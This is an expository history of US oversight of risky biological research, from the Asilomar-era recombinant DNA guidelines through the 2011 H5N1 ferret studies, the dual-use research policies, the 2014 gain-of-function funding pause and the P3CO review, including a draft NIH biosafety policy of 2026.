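The evidence the Asilomar scientists had asked for was mostly reassuring. In 1977 specialists in gut bacteria met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen, even with foreign DNA added. NIH scientists then tested one of the original fears directly. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection, and the mice did not become infected.

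NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several more times over the next few years. By 1982 it had exempted most experiments with the standard strain and replaced its bans with case-by-case review. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and another RAC member proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but NIH kept them as a condition of funding. By 1994, researchers could begin some experiments simply by notifying their local committee (NIH 1994). A researcher still needs the NIH director's approval to give a microbe drug resistance that it isn't known to acquire naturally, if that could make a disease harder to control. This rule is close to the request in Berg's letter.

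The RAC gradually lost its other work too. In 1983 it approved the release of altered bacteria meant to protect crops from frost, but a federal judge blocked the test because NIH had not properly studied the environmental effects. Other agencies soon took charge of such releases. The committee turned to human gene therapy and reviewed the early trials in public. In 1997 NIH removed the committee's power to approve them because the Food and Drug Administration already had to authorize every trial. In 2018 NIH proposed to end its remaining special oversight of gene therapy because much of it duplicated other reviews. It did so in 2019, when it also renamed the committee and broadened its job to advising on emerging biotechnology in general.

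This left most cases to the local committees. NIH continued to amend the guidelines when a new technique worried people. In 2024, for instance, it added provisions on gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population faster than normal inheritance would allow (NIH, 2024).

### Is Asilomar a model of self-regulation?

Admirers of Asilomar can point to much in its favor. The scientists raised the alarm before anyone was hurt and accepted delays to their own work. National rules followed within two years of the letter. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar*, written 25 years after the conference, describes the response as "remarkably swift". The rules also changed as new evidence emerged.

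Compliance was good but imperfect. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted that they had used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified, and said they had destroyed the material. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approvals. NIH punished him by cutting his funding, so in his case at least, enforcement depended on the agency having money to withhold.

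The meeting also succeeded partly because it left out the hardest subjects. The organizers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, and the summary statement covers only accidents. The Soviet Union was then secretly starting a programme to use genetic engineering in weapons. Containment levels would not have addressed that programme or the publication of harmful information. Only in the 2000s did the US government start to build a system for reviewing "experiments of concern", which could be dangerous if deliberately misused.

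A related objection is that the people who wanted to do the research chose the questions. Molecular biologists dominated the meeting, and the public had no voting representatives. The organizers could answer that few other people understood the technique in 1975, and that a wider meeting might have agreed on nothing. The residents of Cambridge weakened that defence a year later, although they could start from guidelines that had already been published.

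It is also hard to tell how much harm the moratorium and the guidelines prevented. They prevented very little if the original experiments were as safe as the later tests suggest. James Watson, another of the 1974 signatories, came to think the alarm had been a mistake. But the scientists could not have known in 1974 what the later tests would show, and finding out more was worth a seven-month delay. Asilomar is a good precedent for pausing early when only a few laboratories can do the work, but not for leaving control to scientists, because NIH had to turn their agreement into rules, and those rules did not bind companies.

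### How well the local committees have worked

Nobody appears to have measured systematically whether institutional biosafety committees prevent accidents or catch dangerous experiments. The evidence consists mainly of individual failures, from which it is hard to tell how common failure is. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred committees for their meeting minutes. It reported that many committees rarely met or could not produce a useful record.

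Some institutions and researchers have failed to report serious problems. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in the laboratory. The university told the CDC only in April 2007, after the Sunshine Project had asked for its records, and later paid a $1 million penalty. After 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, NIH found that researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events in trials using the same type of virus.

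Incident reports released by NIH (2022) include a more ordinary example. The Mayo Clinic reported an incident of 10 February 2020 in a project it had funded itself, so the rules did bring privately funded work to NIH's attention. But the clinic's biosafety office did not learn of the incident until 26 March, 45 days later.

Resources also differ between institutions. Campus safety staff who met NIH officials in February 2026 said that small institutions lacked the means to do everything the rules required, according to an NIH summary (2026). Outsiders can now check some of the committees' work. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* explains that institutions must publish the minutes of every committee meeting since 1 June 2025. The minutes show whether a committee met and what it approved, but not whether the laboratory followed the conditions.

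### The draft policy of August 2026

The guidelines apply to a technique, so a laboratory growing a dangerous but unmodified virus can fall outside them. Many institutions choose to review such work anyway. On 19 August 2026, NIH proposed a policy covering biohazards in general in its *Request for Comment* (2026). The policy would apply to all laboratory research involving biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money, including research that NIH does not fund. It is separate from the July 2026 policy, which bars federal funding for the most dangerous gain-of-function research.

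A comparison by NIH (2026) sets out the main changes:

| | Current guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Work with a known or potential risk to human health that involves genetically modified cells or organisms, natural human pathogens, toxins or prions |
| Incidents that institutions report to NIH | Significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses | Possible or confirmed laboratory infections, releases that could endanger the community, all incidents at containment levels 3 and 4, more serious ones at level 2, and violations at any level |
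| Public access to incident reports | Through a freedom of information request | On the institution's website, including minor incidents that NIH does not receive |
| Low-risk experiments | No delegated review | One or more committee members may approve certain classes for the whole committee |
| Lower containment for the most dangerous pathogens | NIH approves each request | NIH approves the initial request; local committees may approve the same change later |
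| Genetically modified plants | Some experiments need approval | Outside the policy |

Institutions would also have to give NIH a written assurance of compliance, renewed every four years. In a draft reporting form, NIH (2026) asks for the root cause of each incident and a timetable for any corrections not yet made. *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, by CITI Program, a company that trains research staff, describes a proposed centre that would analyse incident data. If NIH sets it up, officials could look for patterns across institutions, which no local committee can do.

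The deadline for reporting may also become much shorter. Institutions now have 30 days to report most incidents, but must report certain exposures immediately. *NIH Wants to Retire the Rulebook Biology Has Used Since 1976* (2026), from Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software, says the draft requires a first report within 24 hours and a full one within 30 days. NIH's own comparison gives no new deadline, so these figures need checking against the policy. A shorter deadline would have made little difference to the Mayo Clinic report, because the delay came before the safety office knew about the incident.

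The biggest gap is still the one Congress left in the 1970s. A company with no NIH funding would still be free to ignore the policy, and NIH has asked the public how it might encourage such institutions to comply voluntarily. ABSA International (2026), the biosafety professionals' association, had called in March for rules that apply regardless of who funds the research. The draft also defines risk only in terms of human health, so it excludes plant pathogens that could devastate crops but do not make people ill.

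Comments closed on 19 October 2026. In June, NIH (2026) planned to finish the policy that autumn, but there is no public sign that it has. The rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, so late April 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the amended 1976 guidelines remain in force.

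## The H5N1 experiments of 2011 and the first US dual-use policies

The organizers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda, and for the next quarter century American rules for biology laboratories dealt mostly with accidents. In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to members of Congress and news organizations, and five people died. The government began to ask whether ordinary research might help an attacker. It soon had an advisory board on the subject, but it still had no policy in 2011, when two laboratories reported that they had altered a dangerous bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets.

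### What existed before 2011

Congress first regulated materials, passing laws in 2001 and 2002 that tightened control of listed pathogens through the Federal Select Agent Program. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), these laws set no rules for publishing results. Publication came under a 1985 presidential directive, which leaves the results of federally funded basic research unrestricted unless an agency classifies them, so officials had very few options between secrecy and openness.

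The National Academies, private bodies that advise the government on science, proposed a way to catch dangerous work earlier. Their 2004 report, usually called the Fink report after its chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink, identified seven kinds of "experiments of concern": those that would defeat a vaccine, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more harmful (or make a harmless one harmful), make it more transmissible, change which species it infects, help it evade detection, or help someone turn it into a weapon. Fink's committee wanted institutional biosafety committees to review such experiments. About 400 American institutions already had these committees for recombinant DNA work, according to the Online Ethics Center's summary of the report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*.

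The government did not require local review of this kind for another ten years, but it accepted the Fink committee's proposal for a national advisory board and chartered NSABB in 2004. Under its original charter, the board could give guidance on particular experiments, advise a university whose own committee had refused a proposal, and suggest policies on publication, but it could not issue orders. In 2007 the board proposed an oversight framework that introduced the category of dual use research of concern (DURC). The government took nearly five years to turn the idea into policy.

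### What the ferret studies found

H5N1 is a bird influenza virus that sometimes infects people who handle birds. About 60 percent of the people known to have been infected had died, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), though the true rate is probably lower because doctors miss mild cases. The virus rarely passed from one person to another, even after years of circulation, and some scientists doubted that it could ever spread easily among people.

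Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately produced forms of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people in influenza research. NIH helped fund both projects. Results in ferrets could not prove that the altered viruses would cause a human pandemic, but they showed that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, which made a natural pandemic more plausible. The studies also described changes to the virus that somebody might make on purpose.

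NIH had wanted research of this kind. In 2006 a panel of experts advised its infectious disease institute to study how influenza viruses pass between animals and people. No federal policy required the institute to consider whether the results might be misused. At Wisconsin, however, a local review covered biosafety and dual use before NIH funded the work, according to *H5N1 Merry-Go-Round* (Mellon 2012), a presentation by one of the university's associate deans. That review did not stop the project or prepare anyone for the dispute over publishing it. NSABB later found that both laboratories had worked under rigorous safety conditions, so the oversight of containment had worked.

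### How the government's advice changed

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta on 12 September 2011. By October Fouchier's group had sent a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's had sent one to *Nature*, and the government asked NSABB to review them. The board unanimously advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. *Dual Use Research of Concern* (Patterson 2012), a presentation by a senior NIH official, dates this advice to November. The government endorsed the advice and made it public on 20 December.

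The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting on the papers in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. The authors presented more data and clarified parts of their drafts, including that Fouchier's virus had not been highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air, which readers of his first draft had not understood. The participants thought it better to publish the full papers late than to publish shortened ones quickly.

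NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers, and heard a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB (2012) said in a press statement that its advice went to the NIH director and the health secretary, whose department would consult the rest of the government. The secretary agreed with the board on 20 April, according to NIH's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, with an expanded account of the safety and security measures. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had granted him an export licence.

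### The arguments over publication

The board disagreed about what a hostile reader could do with Fouchier's paper. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records both views. The majority thought the changes he described did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The six dissenters thought his altered viruses seemed as harmful as the original strain and that somebody could misuse the paper in the near term. They worried less about Kawaoka's paper because he had used less virulent strains.

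The majority stated that Fouchier's paper should leave out any further information that would let a reader make a virus with both properties. Its case therefore depended on its reading of the ferret data, not on a claim that science should always be open. Outsiders cannot fully judge which side was right because part of the evidence was secret.

The two sides also disagreed about how useful the details would be. The majority hoped that health officials could look for the same changes in wild viruses to decide which strains to worry about and which vaccines to stockpile. The dissenters replied that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, and that watching for the laboratory's mutations could distract from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance was too slow to spot a highly transmissible virus before it spread. The dissenters had the stronger argument on this point, at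 least for the short term, because a country that cannot test its poultry promptly can make little use of a list of warning signs. But the majority was claiming a potential benefit, and surveillance could improve.

A stronger reason to publish was international cooperation. H5N1 was circulating mainly outside the United States, and American scientists depended on other governments for samples. The majority feared that those governments would see the United States as withholding information they needed to protect their people. This fear was realistic, because Indonesia had stopped sending H5N1 samples to WHO laboratories in 2007 in a dispute over who would benefit from the resulting vaccines.

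Besides terrorism, the board had feared in 2011 that publishing the details would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely (Butler and Ledford, 2012, *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies*). The new data on how sick the ferrets became did little to address the risk of an accident. The majority itself expected other laboratories to consider similar experiments, and asked the government for guidelines on whether they should go ahead.

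No known attack has drawn on either paper. The National Academies' *Policies governing dual use research in the life sciences are fragmented* (2017) noted that there had been no public reports of a serious biosecurity incident in the United States since the anthrax letters. This is only mildly reassuring, because a published method remains available indefinitely. A journal can publish a withheld detail later but can't take back one it has printed, which was a good reason for the delay of several months. It would have been a good reason for a longer delay if anybody had found a way to share the details safely in the meantime.

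### Why restricted distribution failed

In 2011 the board had wanted the journals to print only the general findings, with the rest shared privately with researchers and health officials who had a legitimate need for it. The government could not compel the authors or journals to comply. Francis Collins, the NIH director, told the board on legal advice that it had no authority to redact a manuscript. The National Academies say the board reversed its position partly because the government could not enforce the redactions and partly because of the new information about the research.

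Each legal tool had a drawback:

- Classification generally applies only to information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, and basic research not clearly related to national security is exempt. In this case one of the laboratories was also in another country.
- If an agency had kept the details in its own files without classifying them, anyone could have requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency would then have needed to find an exemption that applied.
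- American export controls largely exempt published research, but authors who agree to restrict publication may lose the exemption. They might then need a licence to share the details with foreign colleagues. In a timeline that he presented in June 2012, Mellon noted beside the February meeting in Geneva that the manuscript fell under export control.

There were also practical problems, some of which Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, later listed for the National Academies. Someone would have to hold the data, someone would have to decide who qualified to see it, and universities and public health laboratories would have to keep it confidential. He also objected that other scientists could not check or build on the results without seeing the methods. Any list of recipients long enough to help with surveillance would have included people in dozens of countries, and the details would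 probably have leaked.

In March 2012 the board still called for a secure way to share sensitive findings, and the six dissenters agreed. *Nature* decided the same year that it would not, as a general policy, redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. In 2015 and 2016 it sought technical assessments of six papers that raised dual-use concerns and rejected none of them because of the risk.

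### The moratorium of 2012 to 2013

On 20 January 2012, while the papers were still in dispute, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced that they would pause this type of H5N1 experiment for 60 days to allow time for international discussion. A *Science* news report that Patterson reproduced said they also worried about heavy-handed regulation. They later extended the pause, and it lasted about a year.

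Like the moratorium of 1974, this one was voluntary and easier to keep because few laboratories could do the work. But it came much later in the research. Berg and his colleagues had asked for a halt when most of the experiments they feared were still plans. The influenza researchers stopped after two groups had already made the viruses that caused the alarm and written up the results. The pause gave people time to discuss further experiments.

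The researchers declared the pause over in January 2013, but asked colleagues in countries that had not yet settled the conditions for such work, including the United States, to wait. Medical Xpress' *US government to announce new policies for dual use research* (2013) reported that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its conditions on 21 February, the same day the White House released a draft policy for universities. From then on, any proposal expected to produce an H5N1 virus that could spread between mammals through respiratory droplets needed a department-level review before HHS would fund it.

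One criterion was that the researchers expected to share their results widely to benefit global health. The department would therefore avoid funding work whose results it might later want to keep secret. This was more practical than redaction, but it applied only to research funded by one department on one kind of change to one virus.

### The policies of 2012 and 2014

The government issued its first general policy on 29 March 2012, the day the board met to reconsider the papers. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) put the duty on the agencies that fund or conduct research. They had to go through their current and proposed unclassified projects, using at least the original proposals and any progress reports, and ask three questions about each:

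1. Does it involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins? The list included highly pathogenic bird flu, Ebola virus, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in livestock.
2. Does it produce, aim to produce, or seem reasonably likely to produce one of seven effects?
3. Could someone directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat with broad consequences?

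The seven effects were close to Fink's categories. A project qualified if it would:

- make the agent or toxin more harmful
- defeat immunity or a vaccine without a clinical or agricultural justification
- help the agent or toxin resist useful treatments or escape detection
- make it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- change which hosts or tissues it affects
- make a population more susceptible to it
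- create or rebuild an eradicated or extinct agent on the list

Only a project that met all three tests counted as DURC. The agency then had to weigh its risks and benefits and agree on a plan with the researchers to reduce the risks. The plan might change the experiment, add security, or settle in advance how to publish the results. If the plan was not enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, consider classifying the work, or withdraw funding.

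The policy of September 2014 put the main responsibility on universities and other research institutions, which had a year to prepare. HHS argued that they knew their own research best. Researchers had to identify work covered by the policy and refer it to a committee, called an institutional review entity. The committee assessed the project, drew up any plan to reduce the risks and reported to the funding agency. The policy also covered privately funded work with the 15 agents if the institution received federal money for life sciences research. A few weeks later the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research.

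NSABB's role shrank in April 2012, a month after its second vote, when a new version of its charter dropped the power to review and give guidance on specific experiments. The board could still advise on policy, and on particular research if officials asked it to.

### What the rule caught and what it missed

For example, a laboratory with a federal grant might propose an experiment that it expects to make a virus spread more easily between animals. If the virus is on the list, the project needs a review, because greater transmissibility is one of the seven effects. The reviewers then decide whether somebody could directly misuse the results. If the policy had existed, both ferret studies would have reached that stage before NIH funded them.

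Another laboratory proposes the same change to a virus that is not on the list. The answer to the first question is no, so the review ends there, however dangerous the altered virus might be, and even though the same result in a listed virus would have worried the reviewers. The coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases, were not among the 15. Mousepox was not listed either, so the policy would not have covered the 2001 mousepox experiment that helped start the debate, even if the experiment had received American funding. Fink's categories would have covered it because they described what an experiment would do, whatever microbe it used.

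A study could also involve a listed agent and still fall outside the policy. In 2005 two researchers published a mathematical model of a deliberate attack on the milk supply with botulinum toxin, which was later listed. They did no laboratory work and did not alter the toxin, so the study would probably have produced none of the seven effects. NIH knew that the boundaries were uncertain. In *Dual Use Research of Concern*, a presentation on the draft policy for institutions, Bayha (2013) asked for comments on whether to include weakened strains, single genes from listed agents, and work done entirely on computers.

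Speakers who advised the National Academies described the policies as too narrow and too broad. Some work that met the first two tests was harmless, but institutions still had to spend time reviewing it. The officials who wrote the list knew it was incomplete. They had started with the agents they considered most open to deliberate misuse. Patterson told universities in 2012 that the scope might need to change with experience, but five years later the list had the same 15 entries.

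There is still a good case for a list, because two universities will get the same answer from it. A rule based only on effects would have caught the unlisted virus, but it would have required thousands of scientists to recognize a danger in their own work. Many would probably have struggled, since the National Academies found in 2017 that most scientists had little awareness of biosecurity issues.

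In 2016, a speaker told the National Academies about a 2008 paper indicating that few scientists had considered the dual-use potential of their work or had any experience of a biosecurity review. Tim Stearns, a Stanford biologist, wrote that few of his colleagues in a leading department knew of NSABB's work, and that many assumed the rules were for people working on obviously dangerous problems.

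### What is known about the results

Nobody appears to have measured how reliably researchers identified which of their own projects needed review under the two policies. A proper test would have had independent experts check a sample of the projects that researchers had not referred. NIH had a partial safeguard. Under a rule it introduced in 2013, if an institution decided that a project was not DURC, the NIH institute funding it carried out its own analysis and made the final decision. This could correct a mistaken judgement about a project under review, but it could not catch projects that researchers had never referred.

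The March 2012 policy gave agencies 60 days to count their projects that involved a listed agent and, among those, the ones that might produce one of the seven effects. They had 90 days to report how many projects were DURC and what they were doing about the risks, followed by regular updates. The reports went to the president's adviser on homeland security and counterterrorism, but the policy did not require anyone to publish the totals. Without them, the public could not tell whether the policy applied to a handful of projects or hundreds.

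One result became public in June 2017, when a White House official told the National Academies that no agency had reported using voluntary redaction to reduce the risks of a DURC project. Agencies may have dealt with the risks earlier and by other means, as the policy intended, or concluded from the H5N1 dispute that redaction would not work.

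## The US funding pause of 2014 and the reviews that followed

On 17 October 2014, less than a month after publishing its dual-use policy for universities, the government stopped new funding for certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. During the pause, which lasted just over three years, scientists argued about how likely such work was to start a pandemic, and their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million. The pause ended when the health department set up a review for the riskiest proposals. That review examined three projects in nearly five years.

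### What led to the pause

In June 2014, staff at a CDC laboratory sent live anthrax bacteria to a less secure laboratory, believing they had killed them. In July, Food and Drug Administration researchers found vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). The CDC also disclosed that it had sent out a flu sample without realizing it contained a dangerous bird flu strain. Nobody fell ill, and none of these laboratories was doing gain-of-function work at the time. But after federal laboratories had lost track of anthrax and smallpox, it was harder to believe that others would never lose track of an altered flu virus.

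The argument over influenza research had also resumed. That June, Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at Wisconsin, which had made one of the two ferret-transmissible viruses of 2011, described a new virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. On 14 July a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group published a statement warning that newly created pandemic pathogens posed "substantially increased risks" (quoted in ZNetwork's *An Accident Waiting to Happen*). The group wanted to curtail experiments that create such pathogens until somebody had assessed the risks. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that laboratories could do the work safely under existing rules.

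The pause applied to projects that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. Testing of natural strains could continue unless the tests were likely to do the same. The government withheld only new money and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily.

NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service. GAO puts NIH's total at 21 projects. An agency head could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH eventually let at least ten of the 21 projects continue, including some to develop mice for MERS research.

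### An estimate of expected deaths

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and a founder of the Cambridge Working Group, and Thomas Inglesby, who directed a health security centre, supported the pause and wanted a risk assessment in numbers. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, offered an example of how to do one for a virulent flu virus that spreads easily between people. It has four steps:

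1. *A laboratory worker becomes infected.* From 2004 to 2010, American laboratories registered to hold listed pathogens reported four infections at containment level 3, in 2,044 laboratory-years of work. Dividing 4 by 2,044 gives about 0.002, or 0.2 percent per laboratory-year.
2. *The infection spreads out of control.* Simple models put the chance between 5 and 60 percent. Multiplying by 0.002 gives between 0.0001 and 0.0012, so a laboratory would start a pandemic somewhere between once in 10,000 years and once in about 800.
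3. *People die in the pandemic.* Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, then about 7 billion. If the virus killed between 1 and 60 percent of those infected, between 17 million and 1.6 billion people would die.
4. *The expected toll.* Multiplying the low figures (0.0001 and 17 million) gives about 1,700 deaths per laboratory-year. Multiplying the high ones gives about 1.9 million.

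Lipsitch and Inglesby published a rounded range of 2,000 to 1.4 million. Their lowest death toll for a pandemic, 2 million, doesn't follow from their own inputs and looks like a slip, but their final range is about right.

The low-end expected toll of 1,700 deaths a year is an average. Nobody outside the laboratory would die in 9,999 years out of 10,000, and 17 million people would die in the remaining year. The upper figure combines the worst value of every input, including a virus that spreads like pandemic flu and also kills 60 percent of the people it infects, a combination not found in any known flu virus.

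Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted others to challenge their numbers. They acknowledged that their estimate could be too high, because most of this research took place in laboratories with better containment than the average in their data, and a virus able to spread between ferrets might not spread between people. But their infection rate could also be too low. They counted only infections at biosafety level 3 and divided them by 2,044 laboratory-years that included work at other levels, because nobody had published a separate figure for level 3.

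### Fouchier's answer

Ron Fouchier, who had made the other ferret-transmissible virus in Rotterdam, objected that the estimate ignored the precautions in his laboratory. His staff worked through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, took part in animal experiments in pairs, and had been vaccinated against H5N1. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same infection reports and reduced the risk at each step:

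| Reason for reducing the estimate | Fouchier's assumption | Divides the risk by about |
|---|---|---|
| Type of microbe | None of the four infections involved a virus, so he counted fewer than one | 4 |
| Number of staff | 10 people had access, against an average of about 34 per laboratory in the data | 3.4 |
| Better containment and training | At least ten times safer | 10 |
| Vaccination | Prevents 65 percent of infections | 3 |
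| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | Prevent 80 percent of infections | 5 |
| Less virus from a vaccinated and treated worker | One-hundredth of the usual amount | 100 |
| Quarantine | One contact at most, instead of about 100 | 100 |
| A virus adapted to ferrets | Spreads half as well between people | 2 |

The first five reductions bring the chance of an infection to less than one in a million per year for the whole laboratory. The last three make an infection 20,000 times less likely to spread. Fouchier concluded that an infection would spread beyond the laboratory worker less than once in 33 billion years, and called the risk negligible. He also thought that a pandemic would kill far fewer people than Lipsitch and Inglesby had assumed, though he gave no figure.

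Some of these reductions have better support than others. Fouchier knew how many people worked in his laboratory, and trials had measured how well flu vaccines and drugs work. But he admitted that nobody knew how much safety the cabinets and training added, and he assumed a factor of ten. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby called this factor and the one for quarantine arbitrary. They calculated that drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not a hundred times. They also pointed out that many of the workers counted in the original infection figures would already have had vaccines and treatment, so Fouchier was partly counting the same protection twice.

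Fouchier's calculation also had a statistical problem. When nobody has seen an event in a given number of years, the usual upper limit for its true rate is three divided by that number, not one divided by it. And if Fouchier wanted to count only viral infections, he needed the number of years that laboratories had spent working on viruses, which was not public.

The most serious objection is that one mistake can defeat several precautions at once. Quarantine can cut the spread a hundredfold only if staff notice at least 99 infections out of 100, and a worker who does not know about an exposure will not get antiviral drugs. In the CDC accidents of 2014, staff had taken dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless, so the equipment there could not protect the people who received it. Fouchier multiplied his factors together as if each precaution worked independently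 of the others. As with the collider reports, an estimate of once in 33 billion years is a poor guide to the real risk if an unnoticed mistake is far more likely.

The higher estimate may still be wrong for Rotterdam. A well-run laboratory with ten trained staff is probably safer than the average one in the data, perhaps much safer, and Fouchier reported no infections in a decade of transmission studies. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, also questioned his infection rate. Fouchier (2015) responded by citing inspections by Dutch and American officials and arguing that many of the objections would apply equally to research on natural pathogens. The objection to his infection rate would, but an accident with ordinary H5N1 would be unlikely to start a pandemic because the virus spreads poorly between people.

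Fouchier's argument about ferrets also weakens the case for the experiment. If a virus that spreads between ferrets is unlikely to spread between people, the experiment is less risky but also less useful as a warning about natural viruses.

### What Gryphon Scientific found

NIH hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, and the company compared altered viruses with natural ones. Its lead investigator presented the results to NSABB in January 2016. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, reported that a flu virus that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 percent of the people it infected would pose more risk than any known natural strain. Every other combination of traits would pose less risk than the 1918 virus. For bird flu and the coronaviruses, increased transmissibility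 mattered most.

Gryphon's analysts expected only a small minority of accidents with the most contagious flu viruses to cause a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks to become pandemics. They were more worried about deliberate acts than many people in the debate had been. Someone who stole a virus and secretly infected a member of the public would be much more likely to start an outbreak than a sick laboratory worker whom doctors were already monitoring. Such an act would need to happen only once every 50 to 200 years to match the risk from accidents.

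The benefits varied just as much. Changes that help flu viruses grow were essential for making vaccines, and some coronavirus work was critical for developing animals in which to test treatments. The contested experiments contributed less than other data to judging which animal flu viruses might cause a pandemic, though they were useful when a virus first appeared. So a ban on all gain-of-function research would have stopped useful work that carried little extra risk.

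NIH had asked Gryphon for the absolute risk of an accident, the number that Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier had argued about. Gryphon never gave it, and Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explained in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that too much data was missing. They had found that human error was the main source of risk. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the fan was to fail. But they found only one set of human error measurements from biological laboratories, so they had to take most of their error rates from aerospace and nuclear power.

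The United States also had no national record of laboratory accidents and near misses. Ritterson and Casagrande compared this with aviation before the 1974 crash of an airliner near Washington. A few weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. After the crash, the government set up a national system for reporting mistakes without blame. NSABB recommended a similar system for laboratories, but the White House left it out of its 2017 guidance.

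### How the P3CO review worked

NSABB (2016) drew on Gryphon's results and found that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need more oversight. The board recommended an extra review before the government funded research in that subset.

In January 2017 the White House told departments how to design a review, under the name Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). HHS published its version that December and NIH lifted the pause. According to the Congressional Research Service, no other department created one. The rules covered only projects that HHS might fund, and the process had five steps:

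1. A proposal goes through the normal scientific review.
2. If the funding agency is considering paying for it, staff ask whether the work is "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If they think so, they refer it to the department.
3. A group of officials from several fields, coordinated by ASPR, assesses the proposal against eight criteria. Among other things, the benefits must justify the risks, no safer method may answer the question equally well, and the laboratory must be able to do the work safely.
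4. The group recommends whether to fund the project and on what conditions. The recommendation is not binding.
5. The funding agency decides, writes any conditions into the grant, and reports its decision to the group and the White House science office. It then monitors the work.

The definition in the second step covered only enhanced pathogens that were likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to be highly virulent. Natural pathogens did not count, however dangerous they were. HHS also excluded surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing viruses, and vaccine development and production.

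HHS published the criteria but did not disclose how the group applied them, who its members were or what qualifications they had. The chair told GAO that secrecy protected the members, and officials said that some staff had received threats because people associated them with gain-of-function research. That is a good reason to withhold names, but HHS could still have described the members' expertise. Because it did not, GAO could not judge whether the group had the skills it needed. The group cleared the first two projects in 2018, but the public did not learn of the approvals until February 2019, from a news report in *Science*.

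### Three projects

By September 2022 the group had reviewed three proposals, all involving influenza and all from NIH's infectious disease institute. It approved two, both bird flu projects that NIH had first funded in 2013 and then paused. It found the third acceptable with extra safety measures, but the researchers switched to methods that did not need an enhanced pathogen, and NIH funded the revised version.

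The third case suggests that review could make research safer without stopping it. But three cases are few compared with the 21 projects NIH had identified in 2014.

GAO traced part of the problem to the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which HHS had never defined. One expert told GAO that some people might take it to mean a dangerous result was more likely than not, and others that it was certain. Under either reading, a scientist who saw a 20 percent chance of making a pandemic virus would not have to report it, though most people would want somebody to review that risk. NIH officials called the criteria clear, but their own infectious disease institute had written extra guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases. The review group could not ask to see anything the funding agency had not sent, so nobody outside the agency could check its judgement.

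NSABB found that the narrow definition was a second reason. In January 2023, nine days after GAO published its report, the board approved recommendations to widen it. NSABB (2023) warned that officials could miss relevant research if the definition required both high transmissibility and high virulence. A virus that spreads very easily can kill millions even if most patients recover. The board wanted to include pathogens that were at least moderately transmissible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. It also advised ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work.

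There are also more innocent explanations. The board had always expected the riskiest category to be small, and the CDC told GAO it had received no requests to fund such work. Some researchers may have avoided experiments that would need a long review. As with the DURC policies, there is no public sign that anyone independent checked a sample of the proposals NIH did not refer.

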